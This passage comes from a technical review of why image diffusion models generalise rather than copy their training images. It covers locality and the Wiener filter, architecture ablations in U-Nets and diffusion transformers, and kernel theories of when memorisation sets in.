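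Niedoba and colleagues compared both versions with a U-Net on CIFAR-10 and on 64×64 photographs of human and animal faces. The composites had much lower squared error relative to the U-Net than D* did, both on noisy training images and on images from the network's sampling paths. They also generally had lower error than the Wiener filter between σ = 0.3 and 3. Other trained networks matched the U-Net more closely than the composites did, although the diffusion transformer's error was only slightly lower than the composite's.

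Small errors at each step add up during sampling. The composite's samples had the same layout as the network's, such as a brown-haired person against a blue background, but with obvious artefacts. Using 1,000 starting noise images, Niedoba and colleagues measured the SSCD similarity between each formula's samples and those of trained networks. The flexible composite averaged 0.55, just below the 0.6 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used to count two images as the same. D* and the Wiener filter both averaged 0.34.

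### The Wiener filter is local too

The diffusion transformer is also local, which suggests that convolution is not the only cause of locality. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the cause is the data. They start from the Wiener filter, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. Row q of its matrix W = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ gives the response of output pixel q to every input pixel. If only nearby pixels are strongly correlated, the large entries in that row lie near q.

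In a three-pixel example, each pixel has variance 1, the two outer pixels have a correlation of 0.9, like the two eyes in a centred portrait, and the middle pixel is independent of both. At σ = 1, the estimate of the left pixel gives weight 0.37 to the left pixel, 0.28 to the right pixel and 0 to the middle pixel, its direct neighbour. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95, 0.04 and 0. The weights depend on correlation, not distance, and concentrate on the pixel being estimated as the noise falls.

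This accounts for the shrinking patches in trained networks without relying on convolution. It also predicts that the patches will not always be compact squares. Lukoianov and colleagues found simple local patterns in networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are varied and have similar statistics at every position. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the patterns linked related parts of the face, such as the two eyes. Networks with different architectures had patterns close to those of the Wiener filter.

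At high noise, even D* responds this way, because it nearly equals the Wiener filter. The 13×13 square that Niedoba and colleagues measured at σ = 30 may therefore reflect pixel correlations rather than a bias of the network.

### Changing the locality by editing the data

Lukoianov and colleagues tested their explanation by editing the training images to add a correlation between pixels in the shape of the letter W. The edits were too faint to see, but a model trained on the edited images had a W in its response pattern. They report that they can produce arbitrary non-local patterns this way.

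The formula for the Wiener filter shows how an invisible edit can have this effect. Suppose each training image receives a pattern covering 200 pixels, half of them lighter and half darker, with a random strength that changes each pixel by about 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1, or between two and three of the 256 brightness levels. Because the pixels change together, the standard deviation along the pattern is 0.02 × √200 ≈ 0.28. If the original photographs hardly vary along this pattern, the filter removed it as noise before the edit, but now passes half of it at σ = 0.28 and more at lower noise. Each pixel in the pattern then responds to all the others, however far apart they are. The individual responses are weak, about 0.0025, but they add up across the 200 pixels.

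The edit to the data is stronger evidence than the resemblance between networks and the Wiener filter. That resemblance could arise if convolutional networks happened to suit photographs, but changing the data changed the networks' response, so the architecture does not determine the pattern.

### A denoiser that takes its patches from the covariance

Lukoianov and colleagues also used the Wiener filter to replace the fitted patch sizes. Their denoiser keeps Kamb and Ganguli's weighted average of training pixels, but uses the Wiener filter's response at each noise level to choose which noisy pixels to compare. Each output pixel can have its own region of any shape, and finding these regions doesn't require a trained network. On CIFAR-10, animal faces and CelebA-HQ, this denoiser predicted a trained U-Net's images better than any earlier formula they tested.

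In their comparison, the plain Wiener filter also outperformed every earlier formula that modifies D*, including Kamb and Ganguli's, which is awkward for the patch theories. Kamb and Ganguli had compared their formula only with D*, so some of their high r² values may reflect colours and layout that a linear denoiser also gets right.

However, measures based on pixel values favour blurred predictions. Suppose that layout accounts for 80% of the variation in a network's picture and texture for the rest. A formula that returns only the layout reaches r² = 0.80, while one that adds realistic texture in the wrong places reaches only 0.64, because misplaced texture counts as error. Niedoba and colleagues found their patch composite well ahead of the Wiener filter on SSCD similarity, which depends less on exact pixel values. The two results are compatible if the filter is better on average pixel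 values and the patches are better on recognisable detail.

*Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026) treats Lukoianov and colleagues' denoiser as the best available formula and builds on it. The paper compares all the formulas with a U-Net with its attention layers removed, so its rankings apply to convolutional networks and may not carry over to transformers.

### Why both architecture and data matter

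The experiments rule out the simplest version of the architectural explanation, in which a network is local because its receptive field is limited. The receptive field of Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net covers the whole image and that of their ResNet covers 17×17 pixels, but 3×3 patches describe both networks best at the end of sampling. The diffusion transformer became local without convolutions, and the edited images made a network's response non-local.

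The simplest version of the data explanation also fails, because D* has the lowest loss on the same data but does not behave like the networks. Near a training image at low noise, D* returns that image almost regardless of the input, so changing any one pixel barely changes the output. In the two-point example at σ = 0.3 and y = 1, the slope of the exact denoiser is about 0.00000001, compared with 0.92 for the linear one. The covariance determines the response only if something else has already kept the denoiser away from D*. Lukoianov and colleagues obtain the Wiener filter by assuming that the response is the same for every input image, which forces the denoiser to be linear. Their derivation does not explain why a network with millions of parameters ends up near such a solution.

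Trained networks may be local partly because they generalise. For the true distribution of photographs, the best denoiser's response to small changes in its input is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ². At low noise, this response is probably concentrated around each pixel, because nearby pixels contain most of the information that distant ones could add. A network that came close to this denoiser would look local whether or not its architecture had helped it do so.

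Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that trained networks denoised scrambled faces much worse than ordinary ones, which is the best evidence that the architecture does help. The Wiener filter denoises both equally well, and so would a network that simply learned whatever correlations the data contain.

Kamb and Ganguli's table contains similar evidence. On the same MNIST digits, changing the ResNet's padding from zeros to wrapped edges lowered the r² of the local formula from 0.82 to 0.36. That formula uses each pixel's position, which the wrapped network cannot determine. The wrapped network's samples looked more like textures than digits.

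The CelebA results show that a network's use of pixel position depends on both its architecture and its training data. The equivariant local formula describes the ResNet better than the local one does (0.96 against 0.90), but the local formula describes the U-Net better (0.90 against 0.85). The U-Net's patches can reach the image border from anywhere, so it can determine where each pixel is, and its faces are better structured. On the other three datasets, the same U-Net architecture made little or no use of this ability. Position is more useful for faces because eyes and mouths always appear in the same places.

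The data edit does not show that all correlations are equally easy to learn. A U-Net might learn a faint correlation between neighbours sooner, or from fewer images, than an equally strong one between opposite corners. Testing this would require training several architectures on the same edits at different strengths and recording when each pattern appears. Lukoianov and colleagues write in their abstract that the architecture affects image quality, but that its primary role is "to capture locality patterns inherent in the data". Levine and Weiss, who kept the training images fixed and altered the network, conclude that neither dataset statistics nor locality alone explains the new samples.

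## Experiments that change one part of the architecture

Levine and Weiss tested the effect of architecture by training five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces. Four differ from the default in a single design choice each, and all five start sampling from the same noise. Since the data and starting noise are identical, any difference between the samples must come from the network or how it trains.

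### Five U-Nets and three fully connected networks

The default network has three pooling layers, each of which halves the width and height of the image.

| Network | Samples |
|---|---|
| Default, three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces, none identical to a training image |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted images |
| Default with fewer channels | Blurred images |
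| Default with wrap-around padding | Images that ignore position |

Each pooling layer widens the network's view. A filter three pixels wide spans about 12 pixels of the original image after two pooling layers, about 24 after three and about 48 after four. The empirical optimal denoiser D* compares whole images, so a network with a wider view can approximate it more closely. With a narrow view, the estimate for one eye barely depends on where the other eye is, which would explain the distortion.

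The last two networks in the table have the same receptive field as the default, so something else must explain their samples. The network with fewer channels (the separate feature maps that a layer computes) has fewer parameters. Its blurred samples fit Li and colleagues' finding that networks that are small relative to their training set behave most like the Wiener filter, which produces no sharp edges.

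The pooling result is hard to interpret because an extra pooling stage adds layers and parameters as well as widening the receptive field, and Gu and colleagues found that depth and width each change how much a network copies. All the U-Nets trained for 500 epochs, and an EDM model trained for much longer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images does copy. The default network might therefore have copied its training faces eventually, in which case the fourth pooling layer only made copying start earlier. The comparison also relies on looking at samples from each network, not on a measured copying rate.

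Levine and Weiss also trained three multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) on the same faces. In an MLP, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so it has neither locality nor translation equivariance. The MLP with layers 1,000 units wide reproduced its training images. The MLPs with 500 and 100 units per layer produced new images, with less detail from the narrower network. A network can therefore produce new images without being local.

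The width of 1,000 equals the number of training images, which could matter because D* is a weighted sum of the N training images. A last hidden layer with N units can store one image in the outgoing weights of each unit. If an MLP outputs the clean image directly, a narrower last hidden layer confines its outputs to a flat space with at most as many dimensions as the layer has units. A flat space of 500 dimensions generally cannot contain 1,000 different faces. This limit is stricter than the one in the bottleneck theorem, which allows a curved surface.

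A width of 500 units rules out exact copies of the whole training set. It still allows near-copies, because a few hundred principal components capture most of the variation between faces, so part of the change probably comes from training.

### Removing the image border

The wrap-around padding in the last U-Net removes the position information that the image border supplies. The same padding made Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet generate textures instead of MNIST digits, and their equivariant local formula produced similar textures when its patches wrapped around the image border. The loss of position information therefore explains much of the change in output.

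The U-Net result also shows that a wide receptive field does not replace this information. The U-Net's receptive field is much wider than the ResNet's 17×17 patches, but sampling starts from pure noise, in which the border is the only fixed reference. Without the border, nothing favours a face in the centre over a face anywhere else. Pooling preserves a little position information even without the border. After three halvings of resolution, the network treats two positions alike only if they are a multiple of eight pixels apart, but it cannot distinguish one eight-pixel block from another.

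Wrapping also joins opposite edges of the image, which can create patches that don't occur in the original images. On MNIST this hardly matters because all the edges are black. In CelebA's face photos, the left and right backgrounds can differ, so the padding experiment changes the patches as well as the padding.

### Locality in diffusion transformers

A transformer has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. Its attention layers weight image patches, or tokens, by how well each one's "key" vector matches the "query" vector of the receiving token. The attention map is the table of these weights, with one row for each receiving token.

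In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 32×32 images with one token per pixel, so each attention map has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. In a network trained on ten images, the rows looked alike, which means that every pixel drew on much the same set of pixels. With 100,000 training images, the weights lay along diagonals, which means that each pixel drew on pixels near it. The maps changed little from one input image to another.

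The first pattern suits a network that copies training images. D* has a single set of weights for the whole image, so its output at every pixel depends on which training image is present, and a few informative pixels can be enough to identify that image. A network that generalises has no single image to identify, and for most pixels the neighbours are the most useful evidence.

The transformers also generalised better than a U-Net that used the same amount of computation. An and colleagues measured the PSNR gap, which is the difference in denoising quality between training and test images, in decibels. A gap of 3 decibels means the error on test images is twice that on training images. With 1,000 or 10,000 images the transformer's gap was much smaller than the U-Net's, and with 100,000 both gaps were small. Each result averages three training runs on different shuffles of the data, and the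 runs barely differed. Convolution is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, and it did not help in this comparison.

The preprint also reports that the eigenvectors of a transformer's Jacobian lack the waves that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in U-Nets. They were sparse, random-looking patterns at every training-set size. The conference version, *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers*, withdraws the comparison, arguing that this analysis does not apply to networks with a transformer's nonlinear operations. Kadkhodaie and colleagues could write the output as J(y)y only because their networks were linear within small regions.

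Two denoisers can also have nearly equal outputs but very different derivatives. This may be why the transformers and U-Nets that Wang and colleagues trained on separate halves of a face dataset generated similar images, even if their Jacobians differed.

### Restricting the attention windows

To test whether locality causes better generalisation, An and colleagues restricted attention to a square window around each pixel. In their main design, the first six of twelve layers had windows growing from 3×3 to 13×13, and the last six attended to the whole image. They trained networks of two sizes on six datasets for 400,000 steps each. The PSNR gap shrank in every case.

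A smaller gap could arise just because the network fitted its training images less well, so FID is a useful second measure. The table gives FID for the smaller network.

| Layers with windows | CelebA, 10,000 images | CelebA, 100,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 | ImageNet, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.69 | 2.63 | 52.57 | 17.31 |
| First six, 3×3 to 13×13 | 8.46 | 2.55 | 43.87 | 18.07 |
| First nine, 3×3 to 7×7 | 7.23 | 3.10 | 29.25 | 23.79 |
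| First nine, 5×5 to 9×9 | 7.88 | 2.86 | 37.87 | 19.36 |
| Six, alternating with global layers | 11.89 | 2.50 | 37.64 | 18.43 |
| Last six | 18.07 | 2.43 | 59.85 | 17.58 |

With 10,000 images, windows in the early layers improved FID, and the strictest set improved it most. With 100,000 images, the same strict set made FID worse on both datasets. The restriction hurts once there are enough images to learn the longer-range connections. On CelebA, windows in the last six layers gave the worst result with 10,000 images and the best with 100,000.

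This experiment separates locality from network size better than the U-Net experiments do, because attention windows don't change the number of parameters. An and colleagues also reduced the number of parameters by sharing them between attention layers, but this improved generalisation less than the windows did.

The windows do not make the network local in Kamb and Ganguli's sense. Information can travel 1 pixel in a layer with a 3×3 window, 2 pixels in a layer with a 5×5 window, and so on, so six layers with windows from 3×3 to 13×13 together cover a square 43 pixels wide, while the image is only 32 pixels wide. Six unrestricted layers follow, so the full network can still use every pixel. The windows must therefore act by changing which functions the network learns easily.

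The results are not entirely consistent. Using 5×5 windows in six early layers gave an FID of 12.98 on 10,000 CelebA faces, worse than using no windows, even though these windows are smaller on average than the 3×3 to 13×13 set that lowered FID. Variation between runs also limits what can be concluded from the smaller differences. An and colleagues repeated some runs with new random seeds, new data splits and a doubled batch size. For 10,000 photographs of churches, windows cut the larger network's FID by 21% in the first run and 26% in the second. For 100,000 photographs of towers, the same network's FID without windows rose from 3.19 in the first run to 4.45 in the second, while adding windows changed it by only 0.37 and 0.04.

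A square window also only approximates the region a transformer uses. In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) restricted trained transformers to selected patches and measured how quickly the error fell as they added more. They ranked the patches by distance, by the average sensitivity that Niedoba and colleagues used, by the covariance rule of Lukoianov and colleagues, or by the network's own attention on the particular noisy image.

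At low noise, ranking patches by attention gave the lowest error, most clearly when using 32 of the 256 patches in an ImageNet photograph. At high noise, ranking them by distance did as well or better. The useful context at low noise therefore depends on the picture, and formulas with one fixed region per pixel cannot capture this. The attention ranking from a network with 131 million parameters also worked in one with 459 million. This suggests that the useful context depends mainly on the images, although both networks have the same basic design.

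Kang and colleagues also replaced the separate MLP in each layer with one bank of learned vectors that all the layers share. With about the same number of parameters, the samples were as good as before, so some changes to the architecture have little effect on sample quality.

### Attention and coherent images

In a purely local denoiser, distant parts of an image can follow different training images, and attention can prevent this. In Kamb and Ganguli's example with one black and one white training image, a single attention layer with equal weights gives every pixel the mean m of the whole noisy image. A function applied to each pixel separately can then return tanh(1,024m/σ²) for a 32×32 image, which is exactly D*. The model then generates only the two training images instead of new mosaics of them.

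Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, extended the local theory to a convolutional network with one self-attention layer at the end. Their analysis suggests that attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, beyond the size of a patch, and they confirmed this on a dataset designed for the purpose. The finding also fits the pretrained U-Net with attention, whose samples often looked like cleaned-up versions of the local formula's mosaics. However, a test on a specially designed dataset gives little evidence of how much attention contributes on photographs.

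How much distant interaction a network needs depends on the data. *When rule learning breaks* (2025) trains diffusion transformers on bits in groups of G, where each group must satisfy a parity rule, such as containing an even number of ones. Any G − 1 bits of a group look like independent coin flips, so a denoiser must combine all G to gain anything from the rule. For G of three or more, the covariance is also the same as for random bits, so the Wiener filter cannot detect the rule. The transformers learned the rule reliably for small G but failed for large G, and deeper networks succeeded at larger G.

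Photographs seem to need much less long-range attention. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaces every self-attention layer in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with attention inside 13×13 windows, and the images remain coherent. However, Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, so a window covers a much larger part of the image at the coarser levels. The text prompt also reaches every position.

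### Cutting the receptive field at one stage of sampling

A network might need distant pixels at some noise levels and not at others. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, measure this need with the conditional mutual information I(A : C | B), where A is a pixel, B is a ring of pixels around it, and C is the rest of the image. It is the amount of information C adds about A when B is already known. If it is zero, the score at A depends only on A and B.

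The conditional mutual information between a patch A and the pixels beyond a surrounding ring, given the ring, depends on the noise level. For pure noise it is zero because the pixels are independent. For a clean image it is small because the surrounding pixels almost determine A. In between, it can be large. Hu and colleagues prove that if it falls exponentially with the width of the ring at every noise level, local denoisers can reverse the whole noising process with small error. On MNIST, their estimate of it peaked between about σ = 0.4 and 0.7.

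They then trained two kinds of denoiser on MNIST, a standard U-Net and small networks that take only 7×7 pixels as input, and switched between them during sampling. They chose σ = 0.25 to σ = 1 as the critical interval.

| Denoiser between σ = 0.25 and 1 | Denoiser at other noise levels | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Whole image | Clear digits |
| 7×7 | 7×7 | No recognisable digits |
| Whole image | 7×7 | As good as with the whole image throughout |
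| 7×7 | Whole image | Many unrecognisable digits |

Local denoisers therefore fail in a limited range of noise levels and do well enough elsewhere. A sampling step from σ to σ′ keeps only the fraction σ′/σ of the current image, so later estimates largely overwrite an error made at high noise, unless it has already pushed the path towards a different outcome. This is why local denoisers can do well enough at high noise even though networks use large patches there, and even though Kang and colleagues found that keeping the denoising error below a fixed level takes more context as the noise rises.

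In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on two large transformers. DiT-XL generates 256×256 images from a class label, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) generates images from text, here at 512×512. The researchers restricted attention in the trained models to a window around each token, rather than training local networks. Every token could still use the label or prompt. With a radius of three tokens, each window in DiT-XL covers 7×7 of the 16×16 tokens.

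When DiT-XL used windows at every noise level and was asked for a golden retriever, it produced several small dogs, each about the size of a window, that merged smoothly into one another. Using the full network from 20% to 70% of the way along the noise schedule and windows elsewhere gave a more coherent dog than using windows in that interval and the full network elsewhere. The interval corresponds to roughly σ = 0.7 to 12 on DiT-XL's standard schedule, but these values are not comparable with pixel noise because the model adds noise to a compressed version of the image.

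To locate the critical stage more precisely, Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved a shorter interval of full attention along the schedule. Outside the interval, the model used windowed attention and received no class label. Classification errors and FID were lowest when the interval was centred about 40% of the way along the schedule, but both were still high even then because the model had lost so much of its normal input.

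The critical stage coincided with the stage at which denoising requires the class label. Adding noise to a finished image up to about halfway through the schedule and then denoising it without a label usually produced an image of the same class. With more noise, the class often changed. At the critical stage, the paths of different classes separate, as the paths to −1 and +1 do in the two-point example, and choosing between classes requires information from the whole image.

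In SD3, both critical stages lay close to pure noise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues predict from this that stronger models determine an image's global features at higher noise. Two models are little evidence for this trend, and image size could explain the difference. In the black-and-white example, D* starts to favour one colour at σ = 32, the square root of the number of pixels, so this happens at higher noise for larger images.

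The network was also trained without the windows, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar activations inside it and not from missing information. The MNIST experiment avoids this problem because its local networks were trained with their restricted view, but it covers only small greyscale digits. In both experiments, the need for distant pixels is greatest in the middle of the process, but the critical interval is longer in DiT-XL, where σ changes by a factor of about 16, than on MNIST, where it changes by a factor of 4.

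Dodson and colleagues traced all the copying in their CIFAR-10 model to intermediate noise levels too. If the same holds for these models, the network needs a view of the whole image at the same stage at which it can recognise a training image. Restricting the network at that stage to prevent copying would then also make its images less coherent.

### Sparse connectivity and gradient descent

The window experiments suggest that architecture affects which functions are easy to learn, even when the network can represent D*. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* (ICML 2026) proves that memorisation under gradient descent is strictly harder for sparsely connected networks than for fully connected ones. In a sparsely connected network, each neuron receives input from only a few coordinates. Convolutional networks have this property because their filters are small,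 and transformers have it because they process the image in patches.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, explain the mechanism in detail for a simpler problem, in which a network with one hidden layer predicts a number from an image. Gradient descent with a given step size can settle only where the loss is not too sharply curved. They show that this limits the total size of the network's weights, but neurons that respond to very few training inputs count for almost nothing towards the limit, while those that respond to many count heavily. Neurons that each respond to a single training example can therefore have large weights, and a network needs such neurons to memorise.

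Whether such neurons exist depends on the geometry of the inputs. A neuron responds to every input on one side of a flat boundary. When the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, a boundary can separate any one of them from the rest, so a fully connected network can memorise freely. A sparsely connected neuron receives patches instead of whole images. For 50,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, a fully connected neuron receives 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, while a neuron with a 3×3 patch receives about 51 million points in 27 dimensions, which makes isolating a single point much harder.

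Liang and colleagues prove that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and patches that are small compared with the image, the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/6), where N is the number of training examples. This is slow, since halving the gap takes about 64 times as many examples, but comparable guarantees for fully connected networks give no useful limit on the gap for the same data.

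Small patches are not sufficient, as another example from the same paper shows. Points on an ordinary sphere are described by three numbers, which can be placed in nine coordinates with two zeros after each. If every neuron receives three consecutive coordinates, it sees one number and two zeros, so all its inputs lie on a line. If neurons instead receive every third coordinate, one group of inputs contains all three numbers, and the points spread over the whole sphere again. A boundary can then isolate individual examples, even though the data and the patch size have not changed. Liang and colleagues prove that when patches can be isolated in this way, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still satisfy the limit. They find that the small patches of CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to isolate in this way.

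*What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* reports controlled denoising experiments whose results agree with its theorem. It also finds that deep networks trained to predict the clean image keep lower-dimensional representations in their layers. Under the theorem, sparse connectivity makes copying harder but does not rule it out. Levine and Weiss trained a sparsely connected U-Net with four pooling layers on 1,000 faces, and most of its samples were copies of training images.

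## Solvable models of how the denoiser changes during training

Networks that can copy their training images, such as the EDM model that Gu and colleagues trained on 1,000 photographs, usually have to train for a long time before they do. For some simplified networks, researchers can solve the equations of training exactly and see what the network learns early and what it learns late. To copy an image, the network has to fit details that belong to that image alone. With N training images, each contributes only 1/N of the loss, so gradient descent fits those details slowly.

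### Training with a fixed kernel

A training step on one noisy image also changes the network's output on others. The neural tangent kernel K(y, y′) measures by how much. It is the sum, over all parameters, of the derivative of the output at y times the derivative of the output at y′. If the network's error at y′ is e, a small gradient step on y′ changes the output at y by −K(y, y′)·e times the step size.

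The kernel normally changes during training, but in an extremely wide network with suitable starting values, each parameter barely moves and the kernel stays fixed. In this case, known as the lazy regime, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps) has an explicit solution.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, apply this solution to denoising. Each of the N training images appears with m different noises, which gives Nm training inputs with d pixel values each. Let e be the list of the network's errors on these inputs, and let G be the Gram matrix, the table of K for every pair of them. At one noise level, the errors follow

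de/dτ = −(d/Nm) G e,

where τ is training time in convenient units. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue γ, the error shrinks as exp(−dγτ/Nm), so the network learns that pattern in a time of about Nm/(dγ). Suppose that one eigenvalue is 100 times another. When the network has removed 63% of the error along the first pattern, it has removed only 1% along the second. Stopping at time τ therefore acts as a cutoff: the network has learned the patterns with γ above roughly Nm/(dτ) and has hardly begun on the rest.

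### Many noisy copies of each image

Real training draws fresh noise each time an image comes up, so m, the number of noise draws per image, is the number of passes through the data. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) puts m at about 2,000 for standard runs on CIFAR-10 and on 64×64 ImageNet photographs. Fixing the m noises in advance turns training into regression on a finite set of inputs. With m = 1 this is ordinary regression, and as m grows the best solution approaches the empirical optimal denoiser D*.

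For a wide, fully connected network, the kernel depends mainly on the inner product of the two inputs, so K(y, y′) = f(y·y′/d) for some smooth function f. Assume that the average image is zero, that a pixel has average variance v, and that f has slope 1 at zero. Two inputs made from different images have an inner product close to zero, where f is almost a straight line. Two noisy copies of the same image have an inner product of about v, where f lies above that line by some amount c. The Gram matrix is therefore approximately

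G ≈ YᵀY/d + cB + c₀I,

where the columns of Y are the noisy inputs, B has a 1 for every pair of inputs made from the same image, and c₀ is an extra amount for an input paired with itself. A constant term adds one more eigenvalue, which plays no part in the argument.

The eigenvalues of YᵀY/d add up to roughly Nm, and only d of them are nonzero because the inputs have d coordinates, so each is of order Nm/d. Principal component k of the data, with variance λ_k, gives an eigenvalue of (Nm/d)(λ_k + σ²). Its eigenvector lists the coordinate of every noisy input along that component. A network that has learned only these eigenvectors estimates the noise with the best linear function of the input, so it is close to the Wiener filter.

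The matrix B creates the other group. Along component k, the coordinate of each input is the average over the m copies of its image plus that copy's deviation from the average. The large eigenvalue belongs to the sum of the two parts. There is one other combination of them, perpendicular to the sum, and for it YᵀY/d contributes nothing. Only the shared part contributes through B, which gives the eigenvalue

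c₀ + c(m − 1)σ²/(λ_k + σ²).

This is of order m, regardless of the number of training images. By also fitting this pattern, the network can separate image from noise in each training input more accurately than any linear filter could. Doing so requires information about the individual images.

### The ratio of the two learning times

Substituting the two sizes into Nm/(dγ) gives a learning time of order 1 for the global patterns and of order N/d for the image-specific ones. The number of noises, m, cancels in both. For 32×32 grey images, d is 1,024. The table uses m = 2,000 and leaves out constant factors.

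| Training images | Large eigenvalues (Nm/d) | Small eigenvalues (m) | Ratio of learning times (N/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| 32,768 | 64,000 | 2,000 | 32 |
| 200,000 | 391,000 | 2,000 | 195 |

With 1,024 images, the network overfits as soon as it learns anything, but with 200,000 there is a long interval before overfitting in which training can be stopped.

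The constant factors matter at low noise. When m is large, the two eigenvalue formulas give a ratio of (N/d)(λ_k + σ²)²/(cσ²) for component k. For a component with variance 1, the factor (λ_k + σ²)²/σ² is about 4 at σ = 1 and about 50 at σ = 0.14. The network therefore takes far longer to overfit at low noise than at moderate noise. This would fit Dodson and colleagues' finding that a network which copied most of its training set was still far from D* at very small σ.

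The formula also predicts that the interval shrinks for larger images. For example, 32,768 grey images at 64×64 pixels give a ratio of only 8. That prediction is doubtful for photographs, whose pixels are strongly correlated. In a U-Net trained on 32×32 grey faces, Bonnaire et al. measured a ratio of roughly N/330, which has the predicted form but an effective dimension of about 330 instead of 1,024.

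### Why this overfitting is harmful

Overfitting does little harm in many ordinary regression problems, an effect known as benign overfitting. With one noise per image (m = 1), the small group of eigenvalues described above does not exist, and denoising behaves the same way. With many noises per image, the network approaches D*, which is systematically wrong on new images.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues split the error on new images into bias and variance, for the fixed kernel and images with independent pixels. In their numerical solutions, if training stops at the best time, the denoiser's squared bias falls as (d/N)² and its variance as σ²d/N. The squared bias starts to rise when the network begins to learn the small eigenvalues, and at the end of training it is of order 1 however large the training set is.

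Their double-descent paper varies the size of the model instead of the training time, using a two-layer network with p random features, trained to the end. The error on new images starts to rise when p reaches about N and peaks at about Nm, where the model can fit every noisy copy. It then falls again but stays above its earlier minimum. In ordinary regression the peak would come at about N. Here, with m near 2,000, the peak is far beyond the size of most models, so larger models normally do worse if they train to the end without regularisation. With early stopping, the largest U-Nets did best.

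### The two groups in kernels for real faces

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether the two groups appear for photographs by computing the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on 32×32 grey CelebA faces. At σ ≈ 0.05, the eigenvalues split into a group that grows with N and a group that does not. However, the first group contained N eigenvalues, while the theory predicts d. Urfin and colleagues suggest that the uneven, low-dimensional structure of natural images causes this difference. The dependence on N still holds, but the theory's d may not be the number of pixels.

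They then built denoisers from only the r largest eigenvalues, which approximates stopping early. With 3,072 training faces, a small r gave blurry images, and an intermediate r gave new faces that differed from the training faces in gender, hairstyle and accessories. Using every eigenvalue reproduced the training faces. The r at which copying began grew in proportion to N, while the r needed for plausible faces hardly changed. With few images, copying began at a smaller r than plausible faces required. The test for copying started sampling from the same noise samples used in training, which makes copying more likely than fresh noise would.

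The kernel of a real U-Net changes during training. In a U-Net trained on 256 faces, the kernel's individual eigenvalues changed as the share of copies rose from 0% to 86%, but the gap stayed at about the 256th. Adding a training penalty that suppressed the patterns beyond the gap prevented copying, so the small eigenvalues are probably a cause of copying and not only a sign of it.

### Random features and bumps around training images

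Bonnaire et al. had obtained the ratio N/d in 2025 by a different calculation. They train only the second layer of a two-layer network. The first layer is fixed and computes p random features of the noisy image. The data are Gaussian with independent pixels, and the loss averages over the noise exactly, which corresponds to infinite m.

When p is much larger than N, and N much larger than d, the correlation matrix of the features has d eigenvalues of order p/d and N eigenvalues of order p/N, so their ratio is again N/d. The remaining eigenvalues affect neither the training loss nor the test loss. When N exceeds p, the network has too few features to store the images, and only mild overfitting remains even after unlimited training. In this model, generalisation can therefore result from limited size or limited training time, depending on how N compares with p.

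*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* gives a more general argument for any kernel that depends on the distance between its inputs. At low noise, D* differs from the best denoiser for the true distribution mainly in a small region around each training image, where D* pulls the input towards that image. The paper models this difference around one training image as a function that is zero beyond a radius of about σ and points in opposite directions on opposite sides of the image. It then computes the average kernel eigenvalue for this function.

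Two effects make the eigenvalue small. Only 1/N of the noisy training inputs fall inside the region, which gives a factor of 1/N. The function also has opposite signs on opposite sides of the region, so any part of the kernel that is constant across the region cancels. Only the change in the kernel over a distance of about σ contributes, and this is proportional to σ^ν, where ν describes how smooth the kernel is. The network therefore needs a training time of at least order N/σ^ν to fit the function fully.

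For random features ν is 2, so halving the noise level quadruples the time. This agrees with the 1/σ² in the eigenvalue formula of Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues. For the tangent kernel of networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero, ν is 1. In both cases the bound applies to the slowest part of the function. Other parts could be learned sooner, so the argument explains why full memorisation takes a long time but does not determine when copies appear.

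### Simple statistics before complex ones

The network also learns the global patterns at different times. In the fixed-kernel theory, it learns component k in a time proportional to 1/(λ_k + σ²). At σ = 0.1, it learns a component with variance 10 about ninety times faster than one with variance 0.1. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) solves the training of linear denoisers together with the sampling equation, and finds that the time the samples take to reach the right variance along a component falls as a power of that variance. Stopping early therefore leaves errors mainly in fine detail.

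In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found the same progression from the mean and covariance to higher-order statistics in a U-Net trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, they tested it on unseen photographs and on random images drawn from a Gaussian with the photographs' mean and covariance. The loss was the same on both for about the first 1,000 steps, which indicates that the network was using only the mean and covariance. It later did better on the photographs, which requires information beyond those two statistics.

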